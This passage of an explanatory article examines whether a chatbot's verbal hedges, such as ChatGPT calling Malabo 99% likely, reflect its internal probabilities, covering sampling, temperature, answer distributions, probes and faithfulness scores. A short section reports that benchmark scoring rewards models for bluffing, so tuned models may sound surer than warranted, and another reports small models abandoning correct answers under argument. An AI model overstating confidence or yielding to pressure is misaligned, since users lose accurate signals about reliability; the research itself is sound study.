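# Whether a language model's verbal hedges about a factual question reflect its internal probabilities

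## The exchange about Malabo and how a chatbot arrives at an answer

Large language models are computer programs that learn statistical patterns from vast amounts of text and use those patterns to write new text. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on them. When someone asks a chatbot a factual question, the reply sometimes contains a hedge, meaning any wording that marks an answer as uncertain, such as a percentage, a phrase like "almost certainly", or a mention of another possible answer. The model also computes a probability for each possible continuation of the text as it writes. In the last few years, researchers have run many experiments to test whether hedges reflect those probabilities.

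A short exchange from November 2025 shows how the supposition arises. Marianne Freiberger, the editor of the online mathematics magazine *Plus*, had heard a talk by Sinead Williamson, a machine learning researcher at Apple, and had learned from it that one can ask a model how confident it is in an answer. She tried this on the free version of ChatGPT-5, as Freiberger recounts in *Talking about truth with ChatGPT* (2025). Asked for the capital of France, ChatGPT answered Paris and added that it was "completely certain about this". Asked for the capital of Equatorial Guinea, it answered Malabo and put its confidence at 99%. The missing 1% came with a reason. Equatorial Guinea was in the process of moving its capital from Malabo to a new city, Ciudad de la Paz, and the move might already have happened without ChatGPT having registered it. (It had not: the decree that changed the capital came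 in January 2026, according to Africanews' *Equatorial Guinea* (2026).)

Freiberger at first took the 99% for a direct translation of how often "Malabo" had completed the sentence in the training text, but ChatGPT's reply contradicted this when she asked. Her next, more careful guess was that the whole answer, including its mention of a second city, accurately reflected the model's internal probabilities. Malabo would then have an overwhelmingly large probability, Ciudad de la Paz a very small one, and other cities practically none.

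These are three separate claims, and evidence against one need not count against the others. For example, the model might give Malabo about 99% of the probability and most of the rest to Bata, another of the country's cities, leaving almost none for Ciudad de la Paz. ChatGPT would then be about right on the 99% but wrong about the alternative.

Freiberger did not extend her guess to harder questions. She asked whether models can in general put a whole set of internal probabilities into words, and reported that Williamson and her co-authors had answered with a resounding "no" in *SelfReflect* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025), a study of 20 models. That answer leaves the Malabo case open, because a model may fail at this across thousands of questions and still succeed on an easy one, and the capital of a country is about as easy as factual questions get.

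### How a model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes in tokens. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and in English it averages about three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. A common word often takes one token, while a rarer name such as Malabo may take several.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, set out what happens next. Given all the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If *u*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, its probability is

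*p*ᵢ = exp(*u*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The textbook's toy example has a vocabulary of four words and the opening "So long and thanks for". The scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. These are next-token probabilities: the probability that the model gives to each possible next piece of text, given everything before it. The formula never yields exactly zero, so Freiberger's third claim cannot mean that other cities have no probability whatever. It has to mean that their share is negligible.

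The model then picks one token, adds it to the text, and computes new probabilities for the next one. After the question "Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'?" the most likely next token may be "Charles", and after "Charles" the most likely is "Darwin". The model produces the whole reply this way, including the hedge. When ChatGPT wrote that it was 99% sure, the "99" was a token or two, chosen because it was a probable continuation of a text that may already have contained "Malabo". No step in this procedure copies the earlier probability of "Malabo" into the sentence. A model may have learned to produce a number that matches that probability, but the procedure does not guarantee it.

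Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. The resulting text is called the greedy answer, and it is the same every time for the same model and the same input text. Jurafsky and Martin note that chatbots rarely use greedy decoding because its output tends to be generic and repetitive. Chatbots usually use sampling, in which the program draws a token at random in proportion to its probability. With pure sampling, the tail of the distribution contains so many odd tokens that one is drawn fairly often and spoils the sentence, even though each is improbable.

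A setting called temperature lets developers adjust the balance between the two. The program divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax, so a temperature of 1 leaves the scores unchanged. In the toy example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. Temperatures above 1 shrink the differences between words, and at 10 all four have probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27.

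Lowering the temperature can make unlikely answers much rarer. In an invented example, a model asked for the capital of Equatorial Guinea assigns these probabilities, with each name treated as a single token: Malabo 0.97, Ciudad de la Paz 0.02, Bata 0.01. Setting the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The probability of Ciudad de la Paz drops from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 2,400.

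Because sampling involves chance, a model can give different answers to the same question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Freiberger also asked ChatGPT several times how developers make models more accurate and got a different list each time.

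A model's answer distribution for a question is what one would get by asking the question a great many times, always in a fresh conversation, and counting how often each answer came up. The count has to ignore differences of wording. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are three different strings of tokens with the same meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses them to show why one must group replies by meaning before adding up their probabilities. Three tries at the birthday question were enough to show that its distribution is spread out. One would expect the distribution for the Malabo question to be very concentrated, but Freiberger did not ask about the capital again.

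### Training, and which model answered

A model's probabilities come from its training, which has two main phases. In the first, the model goes through an enormous collection of text and predicts each token from those before it. The training procedure penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the penalty. The result is a base model, which Kalai and colleagues describe as an approximation of the distribution of text it learned from, including errors and half-truths. Freiberger's first idea about the 99% is therefore a fair rough picture of where a base model's probability for "Malabo" comes from.

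ChatGPT, however, runs on a base model that developers have trained further in a second phase, called post-training. They train it first on example questions with good answers, then on comparisons in which people mark the better of two replies. A reward-based algorithm makes the preferred kind of reply more probable. Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant and also shifts the model's probabilities, so they no longer reflect only the text from the first phase.

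It can also discourage hedging. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests developers use to compare models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore gains an average of 0.3 points by guessing and none by answering "I don't know". Their example of a bluff is answering "September 30" when "sometime in autumn" would be honest. Tuning models to do well on such tests may make them sound surer than their probabilities warrant.

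Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning, usually hidden from the user, before they reply. The probability of "Malabo" then depends on that reasoning. If the model has just written several sentences about the planned move, it may give Ciudad de la Paz a higher probability than it would have straight after the question.

It is impossible to tell whether this happened in Freiberger's case. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that quickly chooses between them. *Introducing GPT-5* (OpenAI, 2025) adds that free users who reached their limit got a smaller "mini" model instead. ChatGPT could also search the web by default. The reason ChatGPT gave for its doubt suggests that it did not search, since a news search would have shown whether the move had happened. A model that relies on training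 text alone has a knowledge cutoff, the date when that text ends, and a caveat about missing a recent event makes most sense from such a model. But this is an inference from one reported reply. "The probabilities inside ChatGPT" could therefore refer to those of any of several models, which may or may not have generated reasoning before the answer.

### Three kinds of hedge and two ways to judge them

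Freiberger's two questions happened to produce all three kinds of hedge: a phrase ("completely certain"), a number (99%), and a listed alternative (Ciudad de la Paz), which the model named as another possible answer. Phrases and numbers both express confidence in one answer, numbers more precisely, but neither shows what the other possible answers are. Kirchhof and colleagues illustrate the difference with a question about the main city of France. If a model replies that it is 75% sure of Paris, the user learns only that a quarter of the probability lies elsewhere, unless the model adds that the answer could also be Toulouse or Marseille. A list therefore makes a more specific claim than a percentage does, and it can be wrong in more ways, by naming answers that the model would never give or by leaving out ones that it would.

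A hedge is faithful if it matches the model's own answer distribution, whether or not the answer is true. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) say that "I am confident" should mean the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well give a conflicting one. The idea comes from an earlier paper by Yona and other co-authors, *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024). The figure of 99% for Malabo is faithful if about 99 in 100 fresh attempts produce Malabo, and the mention of Ciudad de la Paz is faithful if that city accounts for most of the other answers.

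A model's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model's answers are true. About 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be true, and likewise for every other level. Freiberger had this in mind when she imagined a doctor asking a model for a second opinion. The doctor would feel reassured if the model were 99% confident, but would ask human experts if it were 65% confident. Calibration is a property of many answers, so the Malabo reply alone can't show whether the model is calibrated. Malabo was the capital on the day Freiberger asked, but a single correct answer is consistent with a confidence of either 99% or 60%.

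A hedge can be faithful without being calibrated. Freiberger mentions the common belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has learned this mistake, answers Sydney 95 times in 100, and says it is 95% sure. Its hedge matches its behaviour exactly. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes". If the model has a hundred misconceptions like this one, its hedges about them are all faithful but very poorly calibrated.

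In the reverse case, a model attaches a confidence of 60% to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Yona and colleagues use this example to show that perfect calibration can be of little use. If the model would repeat one answer in 99 of 100 attempts and another in only 30, the 60% figure misstates its confidence in both.

The standards also diverge in real systems. *MetaFaith* (2025) tested several calibration methods on four models, and two of the methods made the models' hedges much less faithful. One prompts the model to gather facts and reflect before stating its confidence, and the other gives more weight to the relevant tokens. The terminology can be confusing because some papers, including *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), use "faithful calibration" to mean that hedges match the model's confidence rather than the facts.

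All three of Freiberger's claims are about faithfulness. Her article also reports Williamson's view that language models are on the whole well calibrated. That view is compatible with the "no" a few paragraphs later, because it concerns the match with the facts, while the "no" concerns the match with the model. Williamson told her audience that she and her colleagues would soon publish research on why models are so well calibrated, and this appears to be the paper she co-wrote with Nakkiran and others. They measured a model's confidence as the share of sampled replies that agree on the most common answer, without asking the model how sure it was. By this measure, base models were well calibrated, but reward-based post-training and reasoning before the answer both disrupted the match. Williamson's view therefore does not carry over to ChatGPT's 99%, because the model wrote that number itself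 and had been through post-training.

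## What "the model's internal probabilities" can mean

Freiberger guessed that ChatGPT's answer reflected the model's "internal probabilities", which she treated as the same thing as its "internal beliefs". Researchers use both phrases for several quantities that can differ greatly. One is the probability of the next token after "The capital of Equatorial Guinea is", and another is the answer distribution. A third is the probability the model gives to the word "True" when asked whether its answer is right. The phrases can also refer to a signal that researchers read from the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output, or to a degree of belief that an observer infers from its behaviour. A hedge can match one of these and not the others, so whether her guess is true depends on which meaning one picks.

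### Counts in the training text

None of the five is the share of training sentences in which "Malabo" completed the phrase, which was Freiberger's first idea. A model that saw one passage thousands of times with different endings would minimize its training penalty on that passage by matching the frequencies of the endings. But most passages a model continues are new to it. The probability of "Malabo" in Freiberger's chat depended on all the text before it, including her request for a confidence level. That exact text probably occurs nowhere in the training data, so the model had no frequency to match and had to generalize from other sentences about the country.

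According to *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), neural language models predict from generalizations instead of storing counts, although they partly track how often a word follows the few words before it. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) built rules from such counts and compared their predictions with those of transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The rules and the transformers had the same most probable next token in 79% of cases on a collection of simple stories and 68% on Wikipedia, so counts account for many of the transformers' top choices but not all.

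Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared exactly twice, once with a correct solution and once with a random error. A model that copied frequencies would give the correct solution half of the probability. The model with 86 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers) gave it 59%, measured against every error that could have occurred. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution got 48.8%, close to the 50% expected from copying. The misconception that Sydney is Australia's capital resembles the consistent rule more than the random errors, so how often each answer appears in the training text may be a fair guide to a model's probabilities there. However, results from small models trained on mathematical problems may not carry over to ChatGPT's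 answers about capitals. Krestnikov also trained models on correct solutions only, and the smallest still gave 36% of the probability to wrong solutions that it had never seen.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a model is more likely to recall a fact the more often it appears in the training text. But even a count of every time the fact appears, in any wording, would not give the model's probability. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) found that models recognize a fact more readily when the common name comes before the rare one than when the order is reversed. If "Equatorial Guinea" is the more common name, a model may be more confident that Equatorial Guinea has Malabo as its capital than that Malabo is the capital of Equatorial Guinea.

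### From tokens to answers

Suppose a model can give only nine replies to the question "What is the capital of Equatorial Guinea?" The probabilities here are invented.

| Reply | Probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Malabo. | 0.500 | Malabo |
| Malabo, on the island of Bioko. | 0.040 | Malabo |
| It's Malabo. | 0.070 | Malabo |
| The capital of Equatorial Guinea is Malabo. | 0.360 | Malabo |
| Ciudad de la Paz. | 0.012 | Ciudad de la Paz |
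| Oyala. | 0.002 | Ciudad de la Paz |
| The capital of Equatorial Guinea is Ciudad de la Paz. | 0.006 | Ciudad de la Paz |
| Bata. | 0.007 | Bata |
| The capital of Equatorial Guinea is Bata. | 0.003 | Bata |

The probability of a whole reply is a product: the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. To get the probability of an answer, one adds up the replies that express it. Nakkiran and colleagues write this as

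P(answer *k* | question) = Σ P(reply *z* | question), summed over all replies *z* that mean *k*.

Malabo gets 0.500 + 0.040 + 0.070 + 0.360 = 0.97. Ciudad de la Paz gets 0.02 and Bata 0.01. These three numbers are the answer distribution.

The next-token probability of "Malabo" depends on its position in the reply. If each name is a single token, "Malabo" has a probability of 0.54 as the first token, because 44% of the replies begin with "The" or "It's". After "The capital of Equatorial Guinea is", its probability is 0.360 / 0.369, or about 0.976. The first figure is lower because of uncertainty about phrasing. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) makes the same point. Token probabilities measure uncertainty over ways of expressing a claim, so each paraphrase may be improbable even if the claim is not. The paper adds that one can sometimes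 sum over all the paraphrases, but that a complex claim has too many, with no clear boundary around them.

Some researchers correct for length instead of merging. Longer replies have lower probabilities because they multiply more factors, so a common remedy is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists this among several ways to estimate confidence from token probabilities, and finds that whether these look better or worse than stated confidence can depend on how the two are compared. The correction can greatly overstate the probability of an alternative answer. If "Ciudad de la Paz" takes four tokens, "Ciudad" has a probability of 0.012, and the other three are then certain, the geometric mean is 0.33, although the model gives that reply only about once in 83 attempts.

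Deciding which answers to merge also takes judgement. Nakkiran and colleagues used another language model to extract a short answer from each reply and group the answers that meant the same. In the invented table, "Oyala" counts towards Ciudad de la Paz because both names refer to the same city, as ArchDaily's *Equatorial Guinea Relocates Its Capital From Malabo to Ciudad de la Paz* notes. A program that only compared spellings would treat them as separate answers. Simple matching can also credit a reply with an answer it rejects. In one recent experiment, a matcher gave credit for Edward Hopper to the reply "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper". A reply such as "Malabo, though the government is moving to Ciudad de la Paz" counts only towards Malabo, because the second city is mentioned but not given as the answer.

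### What changes the answer distribution

An answer distribution depends on the prompt and the sampling procedure as well as the model. In a hypothetical example, changing the prompt to "Now that the government is moving, what is the capital of Equatorial Guinea?" might lower the probability of Malabo from 97% to 85% and raise that of Ciudad de la Paz to 14.5%, even though the model's parameters stay the same.

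Earlier turns of a conversation can matter even more. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) argued with small models until the models accepted a false answer to a question they had previously got right, then asked the question again. Llama 3.2 Instruct 3B gave the correct answer in 16 of 46 cases when the whole argument was still in the conversation, and in 42 of the same 46 when only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement came before the final question. They used greedy decoding, so random sampling does not explain the difference. However, the corresponding differences for the Qwen and DeepSeek models they tested were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

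Temperature changes the distribution more predictably. With the nine replies above, a temperature of 0.5 again cuts Ciudad de la Paz to about 0.04% and leaves Malabo with nearly all the probability. A temperature of 2 gives Malabo 81%, Ciudad de la Paz 12% and Bata 7%. A stated confidence of 99% would be slightly too low at 0.5 and much too high at 2. Researchers usually sample at temperature 1.

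Reasoning before the answer adds another layer of chance, because the model samples the reasoning as well. If *r* stands for a possible piece of reasoning, then

P(answer | question) = Σ P(*r* | question) × P(answer | question, *r*), summed over all *r*.

Suppose the model's reasoning includes a long discussion of the planned move in 10% of attempts. In those attempts it then answers Ciudad de la Paz 15% of the time, compared with 0.5% in the other 90%. The overall probability of that answer is 0.10 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.005 = 0.0195, or about 2%. But once the model has finished reasoning in any single attempt, it gives the city a probability of either 15% or 0.5%, never 2%. A hedge written after the reasoning could therefore match the probabilities in that attempt and misstate the distribution of answers across attempts, or the reverse.

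Nakkiran and colleagues found that reasoning spread out base models' answers to school mathematics problems. The most common answer was almost always right, but its lead over the others was small.

### How many samples it takes

Freiberger had only a chat window, which showed her no probabilities. A user in that position can estimate an answer distribution only by asking the same question repeatedly. In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, an early version of their SelfReflect study, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1 to represent what they call the model's "internal answer distribution". Nakkiran and colleagues also used 50 answers per question.

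Fifty samples are enough to show that a model is torn between several answers, but they are too few for the 1% that ChatGPT left over. If an alternative has a probability of 0.01, the chance that it is missing from all 50 independent samples is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605. It therefore appears at least once only about 39% of the time. To see it at least once with a probability of 95%, one needs the smallest *n* for which

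1 − 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.95.

This gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, so 299 samples are needed. For an alternative with a probability of 2%, 149 are enough. Ciudad de la Paz, which has a probability of 0.04% at a temperature of 0.5, would require about 7,000.

The same arithmetic limits what a unanimous result can show. If a model answers Malabo in all 50 samples, its probability for Malabo could still be as low as about 94%, by the usual 95% standard. Fifty out of 50 would happen 61% of the time if the probability were 99%, and 22% of the time if it were 97%. So 50 samples could show that a model that states 60% greatly understates its probability for Malabo, but they could not show whether a stated 99% matches that probability. They could also easily miss Ciudad de la Paz, even if it had the entire remaining 1%. With access to the model's token probabilities, one can compute the probability of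 particular replies directly instead of estimating it from samples, but only for the replies one thinks of, so the total for an answer is a lower bound.

### Asking the model whether its answer is true

One can also show a model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and measure the probability of the token "True". Lin and colleagues called this the "indirect logit", and most later papers call a close variant P(True). They compared it with two other probabilities, the "answer logit", which is the length-corrected probability of the answer's tokens, and the "verbalized probability", which is the model's stated confidence. They wanted to know whether GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, could learn to express well-calibrated uncertainty in words.

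Their test included arithmetic questions with many right answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208?" There are 46 such primes. A model that spread its answers evenly over them would answer 7 about 2% of the time, but it could still be certain that 7 is a correct answer, with P(True) near 100%. If it said it was "2% sure" of 7, the hedge would match its answer distribution but greatly understate its confidence that 7 is correct.

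The three kinds of probability also differed in how well they predicted correctness. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on addition and subtraction, teaching one version to state a confidence and another to predict "True" or "False". They took the answer logit from GPT-3 without this training. On questions with many right answers, the stated confidence predicted correctness best, with a mean squared error of 22.0 (in percentage terms, where lower is better), against 33.7 for the probability of "True" and 37.4 for the answer logit. On multiplication and division questions with a single right answer, the answer logit did best at 10.4, followed by the probability of "True" at 11.7 and the stated confidence at 15.5.

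A country normally has one capital, which should bring P(True) and the answer distribution closer together. They can still differ, because P(True) concerns one proposed answer at a time. In three separate conversations, a model might give "True" a probability of 0.93 for Malabo, 0.30 for Ciudad de la Paz and 0.02 for Bata (these figures are also invented). The three probabilities do not have to add up to 1, and here they add up to 1.25. The 0.30 for Ciudad de la Paz also does not mean that the model would give that answer 30% of the time.

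### Signals in the activations

Researchers can read a confidence signal from the model's activations instead of its words. The usual tool is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations with weights fitted to predict a property that the researchers already know. The choice of property determines what the probe measures. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, fitted probes to predict whether a model's first answer was correct. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, fitted theirs to predict whether ten sampled answers would disagree. Either signal could be called "the model's internal confidence", but the second concerns the model's answer distribution rather than the facts. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also found that activations just before the answer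 predicted stated and token-based confidence largely independently of each other.

Tran concludes that four of these measures cannot all be estimates of a single confidence, because they respond to different things and change in different ways during the same conversation. In the conversations Tran tested, a simulated user asked again, agreed, or argued for another answer. On the small model Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when accuracy stayed flat or rose, while the length-corrected probability of the answer often went up on the same turns. P(True) hardly moved unless the user proposed a wrong answer. The probe's score rose when the model switched to the right answer, but also when it stuck to a wrong one. The evidence is narrow, since Tran computed P(True) for one model on 200 questions, and on four of the other models the probe's pattern did not hold up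 on new questions.

Ghosh and colleagues found a similar split in five Qwen2.5 models with at most 7 billion parameters. Agreement among samples matched the probes' scores moderately well, as expected given what the probes had learned to predict. Stated confidence was almost unrelated to either, with a correlation of 0.086. It also varied with how they asked for it. They asked for a percentage, one of five verbal labels, or a choice between answering and passing, and the correlations between the three results ranged from −0.07 to 0.25.

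### A belief inferred from behaviour

These are small models by the standards of late 2026, and larger ones are more coherent. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, without examining their internals. They start from the philosophical view that a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. They ask whether a single number inferred from some of a model's responses predicts the others.

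The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, the model reads a patient's profile and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads a transcript of Werewolf, a game whose players have hidden roles, and judges whether a certain player is a werewolf. In the third, it reads the materials of a social science experiment and predicts which of two conditions had the higher average outcome.

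For every case, Smolin and Wilder asked for 16 outputs in separate prompts at temperature 1. One was a numerical probability and two were choices on five-step scales. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient, and 12 of these came with explicit stakes. In one prompt, they told the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least 33.3%. In another, they described missing a sick patient as twice as bad as screening a healthy one. In a third, they offered a bet that won 2 points if the patient was ill and lost 1 point otherwise. Someone who maximizes the expected result would answer "yes" to all three at any probability above one third.

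Their statistical model assumes that one hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 outputs for a case, and that once *z* is fixed the outputs vary independently. The stated probability *s* scatters around *z*:

*s* ~ Beta(*z*φ, (1 − *z*)φ).

This distribution has *z* as its mean, and it becomes narrower as φ grows. For each decision *j*, the chance of a "yes" rises with *z*:

logit P(yes to *j* | *z*) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(*z*), with βⱼ > 0,

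where logit(*z*) = ln(*z* / (1 − *z*)). The five-step scales follow a similar formula. Smolin and Wilder estimated the constants from one set of cases. For new cases they inferred *z* from either the probability judgements or the decisions, and used it to predict the other group.

For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were much less accurate for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions, so one number seems to capture most of what the 16 outputs have in common.

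The result most relevant to hedges uses only the stated probability. Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* from it, predicted each of the other 15 outputs, and compared the results with predictions based on every output except the one being predicted. For the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the larger set's above-chance predictive performance. For example, if the larger set ordered 90% of pairs correctly, the stated probability would order more than 86% correctly. For weak models, it achieved a much smaller share. This is strong evidence that a capable model's stated probability can carry information that also shapes its behavior elsewhere.

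It is weaker evidence that the number is the right size. A measure based on the order of cases would not penalize a model for stating 99% where 90% was appropriate, as long as the cases stayed in order. The statistical model also uses the stated probabilities to set the scale of *z*, so the two agree on average by construction. As a separate, partial check on size, Smolin and Wilder estimated the value of *z* at which each model switched from "no" to "yes" and compared it with the threshold in the prompt. Of the three models they plotted, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds. Weaker models were further off, and they often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision without one.

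Every question in the study has two possible outcomes. One could adapt the method to "Is Malabo the capital of Equatorial Guinea?" by offering a bet that wins 1 point if it is and loses 50 if it is not. The break-even probability is 50/51, or about 98%, so a model should accept if its belief is 99% and decline if it is 97%. But a single *z* would show only the total probability left for answers other than Malabo, not how much of it belongs to Ciudad de la Paz or to Bata. The study's tasks also require a model to weigh evidence in the prompt, whereas naming a capital mostly requires recall.

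Inferred beliefs also vary with reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each write five separate pieces of reasoning about a case, then state a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities for the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Part of an inferred belief is therefore specific to a conversation rather than general to the model.

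A sceptic can accept all these predictions and still deny that they show a belief. A formula may predict a thermostat's behaviour well, but few people would conclude that the thermostat believes the room is cold. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge this objection and do not claim to settle the philosophical question, but they reply that *z* does more than an arbitrary predictor would. It has simple relationships with very different kinds of behaviour, meets conditions that decision theory places on beliefs, and supports predictions about domains and ways of framing a decision that were absent from the data used for fitting. They argue that the more a model behaves like this, the more likely it is that methods relying on the idea of belief will work. This is a good defence of the concept's usefulness, but it does not refute the sceptic. Freiberger's guess does not require an answer to the philosophical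 question, because one can test whether a hedge matches *z* without deciding whether *z* is a belief.

### Why the answer distribution is the default

From here on, "internal probabilities" means the answer distribution unless stated otherwise. It is the only one of the five that directly covers all three of Freiberger's claims, because it gives every city a probability and those probabilities add up to 1. Next-token probabilities also add up to 1, but they mix uncertainty about the capital with uncertainty about the phrasing. P(True) treats each city separately, a probe gives a score whose meaning depends on its training, and *z* has so far covered only questions with two outcomes. Anyone can also estimate the answer distribution by sampling, even if the model's internals are secret.

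A model's next-token probabilities, together with the prompt and the temperature, determine its answer distribution exactly. A tally of answers estimates that distribution, so it measures something internal even though the answers themselves are behaviour. This is harder to defend if the model's activations encode a doubt that never changes its answer. The answer distribution would then look more certain than the model in some sense is, and a hedge that revealed the doubt would count as unfaithful. Whether the answer distribution matches the facts is a separate question.

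The distribution changes with the conditions, so the comparison has to specify them. For the Malabo answer, the natural choice is to send Freiberger's message to the same model in a fresh conversation at temperature 1, sampling any reasoning anew each time.

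## Whether a stated confidence in one answer matches the model's own consistency

ChatGPT's "99%" is easier to test than its mention of a second city, because it concerns a single answer. Researchers can compare it with how often the model gives that answer when asked the same question repeatedly. Most who have done so studied phrases such as "probably" rather than percentages, so they first had to find a way to put the phrases and the repeated answers on the same scale.

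### The faithfulness score

The usual method comes from *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, in which Yona, Aharoni and Geva treat a reply as a series of claims. For example, "Equatorial Guinea is in Africa. I think its capital is Malabo" makes one claim flatly and one hesitantly. Each claim gets two numbers between 0 and 1. Its decisiveness is how sure the wording sounds, which they define as the probability that a reader would give to the claim judging only by the reply. The model's intrinsic confidence in the claim is how rarely its other answers contradict it. To estimate this, they ask the same question *k* more times and compute

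conf(*A*) = 1 − (number of the *k* answers that contradict claim *A*) / *k*.

The measurement used 20 repeats. An answer that is only more specific does not count as a contradiction, so "August 4, 1961" does not contradict "1961", but "1962" does. For a question with one short answer, intrinsic confidence is roughly that answer's share of the answer distribution.

The faithfulness of a reply with *n* claims is 1 minus the average gap between the two numbers:

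faithfulness = 1 − (1/*n*) Σ |dec(*A*ᵢ) − conf(*A*ᵢ)|.

A perfect match scores 1. Hedging too much costs as much as hedging too little.

In the Malabo answer, ChatGPT gave a number, so one can take the decisiveness to be 0.99. Suppose, with invented counts, that 19 of 20 fresh attempts produce Malabo and one produces Ciudad de la Paz. The intrinsic confidence is then 0.95, and the score is 1 − |0.99 − 0.95| = 0.96. If only 12 of the 20 attempts produced Malabo, the score would be 0.61. ChatGPT also claimed, without hedging, that the country was moving its capital. If 2 of the 20 attempts contradicted this second claim, its gap would be 0.10. The gap for Malabo was 0.04, so the average gap would be 0.07 and the score 0.93.

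The calculation leaves out the mention of Ciudad de la Paz as a possible answer. Yona, Aharoni and Geva note that a model can express uncertainty by naming alternatives, as in "either x or y", but they score only explicit hedging of a claim. A high score would therefore support Freiberger's claim about the 99% but be irrelevant to her claim about the second city.

### Why a plain average misleads

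A model judged by its mean score over many questions can do well without ever hedging. Suppose 1,000 questions are sorted into ten bins by the model's intrinsic confidence, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1, with 910 questions in the top bin and 10 in each of the others. The model always sounds completely certain, so its score on each question equals its intrinsic confidence. If every question sits at the midpoint of its bin, the mean score is 0.905. The mean is high because the model is consistent on the 910 easy questions, even though it sounds just as certain about the other 90.

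Yona, Aharoni and Geva correct for this with conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. It averages the scores within each bin first and then averages the ten results. The 10 questions on which the model contradicts itself nearly every time now count as much as the 910 on which it almost never does. In the example,

cMFG = (0.05 + 0.15 + … + 0.95) / 10 = 0.5.

They treat 0.5 as the baseline for a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence. A model that always sounds certain would score 0.5, but other uninformative strategies score higher. A model that attached "50%" to every answer would be off by 0.25 on average across the bins, so its cMFG would be 0.75. One that always said "likely", which people read as about 70%, would score 0.71. A score in the low-to-mid 0.70s is therefore weak evidence that hedges track confidence, unless decisiveness and confidence also rise and fall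 together.

The score has another weakness when a model is nearly always consistent, as it probably would be on a list of capital cities. Most of the bins are then almost empty, so the result depends on a few questions or on how one fills the gaps. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, propose a variant called cMFG*, which averages only over the range of confidence that the model actually shows. This avoids the empty bins but changes the baseline. A model that always sounds certain and whose confidence ranges from 0.6 to 1 gets a cMFG* of 0.8. A cMFG* of 0.75 for one model and a cMFG of 0.65 for another therefore don't show that the first hedges more faithfully.

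### The first results

Yona, Aharoni and Geva tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2024. They used PopQA, whose questions often concern obscure people and works, and Natural Questions, which contains real users' questions. When the prompt asked only for a short answer, none of the models ever hedged. But their answers were unstable, and on PopQA even the most consistent model had an average intrinsic confidence of only about 0.8. The cMFG scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57.

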